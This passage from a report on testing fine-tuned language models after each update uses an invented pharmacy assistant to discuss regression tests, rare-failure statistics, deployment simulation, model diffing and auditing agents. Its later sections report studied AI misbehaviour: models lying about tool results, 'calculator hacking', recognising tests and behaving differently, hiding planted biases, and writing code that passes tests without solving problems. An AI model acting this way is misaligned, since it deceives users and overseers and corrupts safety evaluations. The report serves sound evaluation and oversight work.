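Here δ is 0. If the gate approves the dangerous reply only 1 per cent of the time, it must block the harmless one at least 99 per cent of the time. The pharmacy can give the gate more information, such as the customer's prescription record, or allow only replies that are safe for both customers, such as a question about their other medicines. Otherwise, it has to use the fallback. Referring the customer to a pharmacist is reasonable for a sore back, but not for chest pain.

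Even when the conversation contains enough information, current filters may not use it well. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. One filter blocked 98.6 per cent of the dangerous requests and 7.4 per cent of the harmless questions, while another blocked 46 per cent and 0.2 per cent. These filters screened the user's question, so they would not help the customer on warfarin, whose question is innocent. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that filters let through a large share of requests to write misinformation, including some about public health.

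Prompt instructions cannot replace a gate, because they work only if the model follows them, and fine-tuning can change how reliably it does so. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) gave six models explicit instructions to avoid known errors, such as assuming facts about a patient's condition. On average, 47.5 per cent of responses still contained at least one error.

### What a team can use now

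For large language models, external containment is the most useful of these approaches today, but it restores locality only where ordinary software can check a precise rule. Selected safety data is cheap enough to be worth adding to most training runs, although it does not let the team skip any analysis or tests. The pharmacy might divide its hazards like this:

| Hazard | Outer safeguard | Still valid after fine-tuning | Needs checking again |
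|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an unsafe combination safe | Software checks named and prescribed medicines against a database and shows a fixed warning | Warnings for combinations it recognises | Advice involving any other medicine or wording |
| Fails to send a customer to emergency care | Listed phrases such as "chest pain" bring up a fixed emergency message | The message for those phrases | Emergencies described in other words |
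| Puts a customer off a medicine they need | No precise rule available | Nothing | All such advice |
| Reveals health details | Software releases records only to the customer who has logged in | Protection of stored records | Details memorised from transcripts |

The chain can enlarge the third column by giving the assistant less freedom. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, has the model fill in a structured record of its proposed action, which separate software can check more easily than free text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical assistant that must not give patients individual advice. A second AI agent screens each reply and can revise it up to three times. However, this agent also relies on a prompted language model and can make mistakes.

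The pharmacy could go further and let the assistant choose only from answers that pharmacists have written. Fine-tuning could then make it choose the wrong answer, but could not change the text of the answers. If a small classifier on top of a frozen model made the choice, the team could also put certified limits on the classifier's weights. The assistant would be much easier to analyse after each update, but it would have to refer every customer whose question did not fit a prepared answer.

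## Testing an update against earlier versions

After each update, a team has to test the behaviour that its safeguards do not protect. Software engineers rerun old tests after a change, which they call regression testing, and they usually use trace links to choose which tests to run. Without such links for a model's weights, the team has to rerun the tests for every listed hazard, whatever the update was for.

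### A regression test for one hazard

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of such a test for a model that offers medical advice. The hazard is that the model fails to send a user with urgent symptoms to emergency care. The test prompts describe such symptoms, and the score is the share of replies that tell the user to call for help at once. The original model scores 85 per cent. It scores 90 per cent after fine-tuning on medical facts, but only 20 per cent after its developers prompt it to reason step by step. With a threshold of 10 points, only the second change counts as a shift in behaviour.

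A team that updates its model regularly could run the test like this:

1. Write prompts for every hazard and link each prompt to the hazard it covers.
2. Fix the standing instructions, the sampling settings and the method of scoring.
3. Decide how much worsening to accept.
4. Give both versions the same prompts and score each pair of replies.
5. Read every reply that got worse.

The third step has to come before the fourth for the same reason that the pharmacy sets its tolerable rates before it sees any results. The team reruns the old version, even though it has scores from last time, because server software and hardware also change, and the team needs to rule these out as causes of any difference in scores. Even a careful test covers only the hazards on the list, and it can mislead if the model can tell a test from real use.

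### What an average hides

Suppose a team tests two versions on 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent. The results could look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 400 | 600 |

The 300 cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure the negative flip rate as a share of the answers the old version got right, which here is 300 / 9,000, or 3.3 per cent. Accuracy would have risen by the same one point if the new version had corrected 100 wrong answers and introduced no negative flips.

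Real updates can involve a lot of this churn. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it was reliably better on 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, and was reliably better on 15.3 per cent and reliably worse on 12.7 per cent. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in economics and psychology. A new release probably changes a model much more than two weeks of fine-tuning would, so these figures don't predict the effect of small updates. Some of the worsening is also expected, because a model has little room to improve on questions it almost always gets right.

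For hazard analysis, the list of flips is more useful than the rate. Unlike a number in a weight diff, each negative flip is a specific behaviour that got worse, on a prompt already linked to a hazard. The 300 flips might all be trivial, or ten of them might be dangerous advice, so someone has to read them.

A team could run fewer tests if it could predict which answers will flip. Sheng and Lu looked for predictors in six version changes, using multiple-choice, maths and coding tasks. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the old model's low confidence was a fairly good predictor. In the five updates between similar models, it ranked a flip above an unchanged answer 74 to 84 per cent of the time. On one coding benchmark the figure was 44 to 64 per cent, where 50 is chance, although each update produced only 10 to 17 flips there. None of the other predictors worked everywhere. A team therefore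 can't safely limit its regression tests to questions on which the old version had low confidence.

### Reducing negative flips

Developers can train a new version to make fewer negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several methods, including distillation, in which the new model learns to match the old one's outputs as well as fit the new data. One variant trains the model to keep its negative flip rate within a set limit. Developers can also use weights partway between those of the old and new versions, an option *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions. Cacioli cites a 2024 method called MUSCLE, which reduced negative flips by up to 40 per cent by training a small adapter for compatibility with the old version.

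A model trained to preserve its old answers may learn less from the update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies classifiers that gain new categories. Its method preserves the margin by which an old category outscores the others, so that a slight shift doesn't change the answer. This reduces flips, but on its own it can leave the model weak on the new categories.

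Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model in service and sending it the 10 per cent of requests that looked most likely to flip. In one maths test this caught 40 per cent of the flips. But the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, and only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. They also chose the warning sign for each case after seeing the results, whereas a company would have to choose it beforehand.

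All these methods aim to reduce the number of flips, regardless of how bad each one is. Cutting flips by 40 per cent could leave every dangerous one in place, so a team using one of these methods still has to read the flips that remain.

### Telling a real change from noise

Some answers change even when nobody has changed the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. Rounding errors changed the score on 1.3 per cent of the questions. Moving the model to different hardware changed the score on 2.7 per cent.

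McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is a recommended way to compare two versions of a model on the same cases. It ignores every case that both versions got right or both got wrong. The test assumes that the update made the model neither better nor worse overall, so each remaining case is equally likely to favor either version. It then calculates the chance of a split at least as bad for the update as the observed one.

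Suppose an update made 60 of 4,000 answers worse and 35 better, lowering accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that 60 or more of the 95 changed answers would get worse is about 0.7 per cent, so the update has probably done harm. If the team had treated the two accuracies, both around 90 per cent, as coming from separate sets of prompts, it would have put the chance of such a drop at about 18 per cent and probably dismissed it.

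With this test, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger Llama model. They were studying ways to run models more cheaply, but the test works for any two versions. They also suggested running the original model ten times with a little randomness and dropping the questions whose score never changed. This cut one benchmark almost in half and kept 86 to 89 per cent of the flips that later appeared in two compressed versions. When testing a fine-tuned model for a hazard, however, a team should keep the questions that the old version always answered safely, because a new failure would matter most there.

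Repeating each prompt also helps. Cacioli compared ten runs per question with a single run for the Llama pair. The single run missed 42 per cent of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

### How much safety scores vary

Safety scores also vary between runs, and they can vary more after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues gave the same models their 440 unsafe requests five times, with moderate randomness in the replies. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals. One model refused to write abuse about Asian students in one run and wrote it in another.

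Small changes to the training and test settings also affected the scores. The largest gap in compliance between two random seeds was nine points, or about 40 requests. Adding randomness to the replies raised the average compliance of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

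Later work has found similar variation elsewhere. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), repeating a safety test of 100 adversarial prompts with five seeds gave standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the training seed moved scores by about twice the usual sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item test.

The choice of test can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same group as Fraser, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths. The tuned model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. For their smallest model, one automatic judge rated fewer replies as harmful as training went on, while a second rated more of them as compliant. The judges were measuring different things, since a model can answer a harmful request without giving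 dangerous help. The researchers advise measuring whether replies are coherent and putting safety questions into the same format as the training task.

A team deciding whether to release a checkpoint has to allow only for variation between runs of that checkpoint. It also has to consider other training seeds if it wants to know whether the new data caused a problem. Ciaperoni and colleagues call for placebo controls to test this. For example, a team could repeat the training with the previous batch of data and a new seed, and see whether the model still gets worse.

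### Sample sizes for rare failures

The hazards that matter most should be rare, which makes them expensive to measure. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team therefore needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. The pharmacy used the same rule to arrive at its 15,600 conversations. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*.

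Comparing two versions takes even more trials at a given failure rate. Suppose a team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For rare failures, each version needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

trials, where 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.842 from the 80 per cent. For a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000, this is about 185,000 trials per version.

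| Failure rate | Trials without a failure to show the rate is lower | Trials per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,850,000 |

Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce these numbers, but only if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. In the best case, where the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and on some others, about 67,000 prompts would be enough to detect the rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000.

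The trials also have to be independent for the formula to hold. If a team writes 300 prompts and has a language model paraphrase each one 1,000 times, it has 300,000 prompts but much less evidence than 300,000 independent trials would provide, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle most of the others.

Scoring the replies is also difficult. If a person took one minute per reply, 370,000 replies would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly three working years, for one hazard and one update. An automatic judge is much faster, but if it wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, it will flag about 185 safe replies per version alongside 19 to 37 real failures. People can check a few hundred flagged replies, but this won't catch the failures that the judge missed.

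A more practical approach is to test only situations in which the hazard can occur. If one conversation in 100 involves a dangerous combination of medicines, a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 conversations becomes 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous ones, and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough. This result depends on the accuracy of the one-in-100 estimate and on how closely the test conversations resemble real dangerous ones. If customers describe their medicines in ways the testers did not anticipate, the test result does not apply to those conversations.

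### False alarms and false approvals

A team with a long list of hazards will get false alarms. If it tests 20 independent categories at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

With an update every two weeks, the team should expect 26 false alarms a year. It may well start to ignore alarms, including the real ones.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. The team then tests each of the 20 categories at the 0.25 per cent level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent per update, but makes real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the team would need about 400,000 trials per version instead of 185,000.

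Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the categories into one decision. A team can pool all the flips into a single paired test, which works best when a model has got slightly worse at everything. It can also take the category with the worst result and compare it with how bad the worst of 20 would look by chance, which is better at finding damage in a single category. Fisher's method, which combines the evidence from separate tests, falls between the two. For listed hazards, testing the worst category makes more sense than pooling, because pooling could hide a serious problem in one category among 19 that have none.

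All these tests treat an update as harmless until the data show otherwise. With few prompts, they will miss most harmful updates, so "no significant worsening" is then weak evidence of safety. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, studied updates to medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They treat an update as unacceptable until the data show that it meets the required standard, and their method controls the risk of approving a bad one.

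If an update has to pass in all 20 categories, the team doesn't need to correct for the number of categories, because a dangerous update must still pass the test in the category where it is dangerous. But the number of attempts does matter. If a team proposed 26 unacceptable updates and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 74 per cent. The same problem arises when a team responds to a failed test by retraining with a new seed and testing again until a checkpoint passes.

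Reusing the same prompts makes false approvals even more likely, because developers learn from the results and gradually fit the model to the test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues limit this by telling developers only whether an update passed, but each answer can still influence what developers try next. Over 26 updates, the different sequences of answers could lead to about 67 million different proposals, and a plain Bonferroni correction would divide the 5 per cent among all of them. Their less strict methods pass an approved update's share of the 5 per cent on to later tests, and some also account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, these methods kept false approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates.

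### Slow drift and the reference version

Suppose each update makes a failure 3 per cent more frequent, in relative terms. After 26 updates, the rate has grown by a factor of

1.03²⁶ = 2.16.

If the rate started at 10 per 100,000, it is now almost 22. But the first update raised it only to 10.3, and detecting that increase would take about 139 million trials per version, so a team that compares each version only with the previous one would see nothing wrong all year.

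A threshold on each step can miss a gradual decline. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change from the previous checkpoint. With their threshold of 10 points, five successive drops of 9 points could take the emergency-care score from 90 to 45 per cent without counting as a shift.

The remedy is to compare every update with a reference version, a fixed earlier version that the team has fully analysed. In the example where the rate rises 3 per cent with each update, it will have doubled by the twenty-fourth, and a test with 185,000 trials per version would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Reaching that update still takes most of a year, so for a severe hazard the team would want a larger test to detect the increase sooner.

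In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this kind of drift in a diagnostic program. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. The approval rule allowed either measure to be up to 5 points worse, as long as the other improved. Both measures fell from about 79 to 72 per cent when each version was compared only with the last approved one, but stayed at about 78 per cent when each was compared with the original.

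But a fixed reference can also be too weak. In another simulation, the program started at 70 per cent on both measures, improved for a while, and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing each update with the original version alone allowed most of the declines, because even a version much worse than the one before it was still better than the original, and the program ended at about 75 per cent. Comparing each update with every previously approved version brought the program to about 80 per cent. That policy had also kept the program at about 78 per cent in the first simulation, so it worked for both kinds of change.

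The policy includes an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the team gets that part back when the test leaves the window. But the policy can take longer to approve good updates. The simulations assume that the patients stay the same and that new test data arrives in every round.

A company with a language model could approximate this by testing each update against the reference version, the last approved version and whichever version has done best on each severe hazard. It would have to keep the weights of these versions and software that can run them. Keeping them also lets the company replace its prompts regularly, since a paired comparison only requires both versions to answer the same prompts. When the team adds a hazard to its list, it can run the new prompts on the old versions to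 find out whether the problem began with the latest update or earlier.

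## Searching for harmful behaviour nobody listed

Regression tests cover only the hazards that a team has thought of. Suppose version 8 of the pharmacy's assistant has started telling customers that they can crush slow-release tablets. Crushing them can release the whole dose at once. If nobody wrote a test prompt about crushing tablets, version 8 could pass every test. To find a change like this, the team has to examine what the new version does without first deciding what to look for.

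### Replaying past conversations

A company's own users are a good source of situations that its testers would not think of. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

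1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add any that matter.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
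5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The third step is the one that can find behaviour nobody listed, even in conversations that the old model handled well.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They used conversations with each release to forecast the next release's rates of misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content, harassment and lying about a tool's results. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. They fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after its release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

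For nine categories of forbidden content over three releases, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But a team can't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation had a much smaller advantage, with 20 correct predictions to the difficult prompts' 16.

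The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
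| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's deployment simulation clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often, but gave no warning about emotional dependence. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation may still be useful because, unlike an assumption of no change, it can warn of an increase. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Two weeks of fine-tuning probably changes most rates only slightly, so for a team that fine-tunes often, many of the changes that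 a simulation predicts may not be real.

### Calculator hacking

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour 21-fold. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. They concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

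A smaller company may not be able to build such a copy, but it can replay the same conversations with both the old and the new version. Any flaw in the simulation should then affect both versions, so comparing them may still be informative.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find a new kind of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases. Their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before release, but they established this afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. One such success is little evidence of how often the audit would miss something.

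For GPT-5.4, they looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. They designed this check to rule out anything more frequent than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times. If the pharmacy had 20,000 conversations to replay, the same standard would rule out only behaviour more frequent than about 1 in 1,000 replies.

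### Rare events, new uses and tools

Even at OpenAI's scale, the simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The pharmacy's limit for revealing health details was 1 in 1,000,000 replies, so the pharmacy would need other methods for that hazard. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where problems are more likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they have not yet done this.

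Old conversations also cannot represent a new use. If the chain starts offering its assistant to care homes, its existing logs will contain no questions from care-home staff. The chain could use conversations from elsewhere, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

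Testing is also harder when the assistant can use tools. The pharmacy can't let an untested version send real emails or change real orders, so it has to simulate those systems. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

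### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a regression test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The detector classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of ordinary evaluation runs as evaluations, depending on the evaluation, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misjudged seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

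A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also used a monitor to read the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned that it was in an evaluation in 26.8 per cent of runs designed to reveal scheming, such as secretly sabotaging a task, but in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The monitor also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated conversations. This is reasonable evidence that recognising a test can distort the results, although it does not show by how much.

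Each fine-tuning update could change how readily the model recognises tests, so version 8 might score better than version 7 on every hazard without being any safer for customers. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by placing its hazard prompts in transcripts of real conversations. For example, it could take a chat about a late delivery and replace the customer's last message with a question about ibuprofen.

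### Comparing the replies of two versions

Deployment simulation mostly studies the new model by itself, whereas model diffing compares two versions to describe what changed, much as a code diff does for software. The comparison can use the models' replies, the probabilities they give to each possible next word, or their internal activations.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that use only the two versions' replies. Both versions answered 1,000 WildChat prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group in a sentence such as "the new version uses more tables". The other method runs the replies through a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder to split that model's activations into features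 (patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or style). It then looks for features that are active more often in one version's replies. An automatic judge checks both methods' claims on 500 new prompts.

Both methods worked well on a Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, an example of emergent misalignment. Both detected that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the test cases. The simpler method also detected that the average length of its replies had fallen from 496 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68.

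They also found undocumented changes in a commercial product. Google's preview of a new Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9 per cent of replies, compared with 0.7 per cent for the stable version, and used mathematical notation about twice as often. These changes are harmless, but a change log should list them.

A third test used a Gemma model already trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither method found this planted behaviour. Both reported shorter, less detailed replies and occasional garbled text, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption had never appeared in the model's replies to the test prompts. Few of those prompts were likely to bring it out, and even suitable prompts did so only rarely and inconsistently.

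The pharmacy can improve its chances by using its own customers' conversations instead of WildChat. But if none of those customers asked about crushing a tablet, comparing replies will not reveal the new advice.

### Comparing probabilities and internal features

A model's next-word scores can reveal changes that its replies do not. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is". The old version scores "sunny" at 8.0 and "chocolate" at 1.0, while the new one scores them at 8.1 and 2.5. Both versions will almost certainly write "sunny", but something in the training has made the new one more likely to write "chocolate" than the old one was.

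Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, turned this idea into a simple procedure:

1. Give both versions the same ordinary web text, which need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each position, subtract the old version's score for every possible next token from the new version's score.
3. Note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Repeat this at 30,000 positions and list the tokens that came up most often.

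They tested Diff Mining on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd biases and to hide them. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and another concerned the programming language Kotlin. In the original contest to uncover such biases, not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the 52 biases in a single pass, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin". The results depended on the choice of text. For example, Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about using colour words in Spanish answers.

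But the output is only a list of words. Someone who sees "chocolate" still has to work out that the model puts it in the wrong recipes, and Kocher and colleagues could match words to biases because they had the list of biases. For the pharmacy, a word such as "ibuprofen" would mean little because it appears throughout the new transcripts. The method also lists only words that have become more likely. If version 8 has stopped asking customers about their other medicines, the main change may be that some words have become less likely.

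Other methods compare the two versions' internal features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, warn that these methods can report a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed how the model represents an old one, and advise treating such findings as hypotheses. The method described in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) passed a basic check by reporting no differences between two identical copies of a Llama model. A harder and more useful check would compare versions trained on harmless data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried on unmodified planted backdoors, but tests with control models showed that some apparent detections in their study were false.

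### Automated auditing agents

A team that updates its model every two weeks will want to automate some of the work of following up these clues. An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, forms a theory about its behaviour and tests that theory.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was further trained not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

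With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

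Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. The basic agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17. Agreeing with mistaken users would be a serious hazard in a pharmacy. Giving the agent summaries of conversations from a standard set of test scenarios raised its score on this behaviour to 41 of 64, but lowered its score on animal welfare to 37, apparently because the agent relied on the summaries and explored less.

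The agents often failed to use evidence available to them. In two-thirds of the investigations where they could have the target continue plain text but had to write the openings themselves, they never did. In another case, the planted behaviour was to write programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The agent's tools pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

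These rates may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Accidental side effects should be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to hide them, but they may be harder to recognise if they are more diffuse than a planted behaviour. Newer agents would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results do not measure how often an agent would report a problem in a harmless update.

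### Asking the model what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of one model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on can be applied to any later fine-tune of the original model. An auditing agent with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time on the AuditBench models. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their best tool, so the advantage may be very small.

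The add-on could suit a company that makes many versions of one model, because it takes many resources to build but few to reuse. The company should build it on its reference version and keep it. In a test with two planted behaviours, models reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when the behaviours were newer than the add-on, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the model it was built on already had them. The method also has a high false-positive rate, because models often report behaviours from the add-on's training examples.

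Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on a problem much closer to the pharmacy's. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published by other people, measured how each differed in safety from its original, and trained an add-on to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. On new models and new categories of harm, it was right 56.3 per cent of the time for Qwen models and 51.9 per cent for Gemma models. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4 and 51.0 per cent. So far, self-reports of accidental side effects are little better than guessing. The test also asked only about named categories of harm, so it didn't show whether the models could report anything unexpected.

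### Writing the missing part of the change log

These methods can supply part of what a change log lacks. They work best for changes that are common and visible in ordinary use, and comparing replies to real conversations is probably the best place for most teams to start. It needs no access to the weights, and it produces plain sentences that an analyst can connect to a hazard. For the pharmacy, the results might look like this invented example:

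| Difference between versions 7 and 8 | How the team found it | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Asks fewer questions before recommending a medicine | Comparing replies to past conversations | Reopens the hazard of unsafe combinations and adds prompts in which customers do not mention their other medicines |
| Uses more tables | Comparing replies to past conversations | Checks that warnings still appear in full |
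| "Crush" and "dissolve" have become more likely | Diff Mining | Asks how to take various tablets, and discovers the advice about slow-release ones |
| Gives way when a customer insists | Auditing agent | Reopens the hazard of unsafe doses and tests requests from insistent customers |

With a list like this, the team can reopen parts of its hazard analysis that the update record gave it no reason to question. The team still needs to test the other parts before keeping them, because Kempf and colleagues' methods missed a behaviour that was certainly there, and the auditing agent missed about four in ten behaviours even with its best tools.

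Both a pharmacist and the model team should read the list. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents often had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. A software engineer could easily miss the significance of the word "crush" in the same way, whereas a pharmacist would know that crushing some tablets is dangerous.

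## Releasing an update in stages, monitoring it and reverting it

After these tests, version 8 of the pharmacy's assistant may still give dangerous answers that they missed. The company can limit the harm by giving version 8 to a few customers first, watching what it does, and keeping version 7 ready to restore if needed. These steps are called staged rollout, monitoring and rollback.

### The release decision

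Before any customer uses version 8, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Some of the pharmacy's limits are so low that its tests can't confirm them, so the decision takes judgment, and a team with a deadline may judge too generously. The team should set its conditions for release, like the tolerable rates, before the results arrive. The pharmacy might release version 8 only if:

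- no hazard exceeds its tolerable rate in the tests
- a pharmacist has read every reply that got worse on a severe hazard
- the team has followed up every concern from people who tried version 8 by hand
- the person who approves the release did not train the model and has the authority to refuse

The update record should include the decision and any objections to it. If version 8 later harms someone, the company can check whether anyone objected and how it responded.

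### The stages

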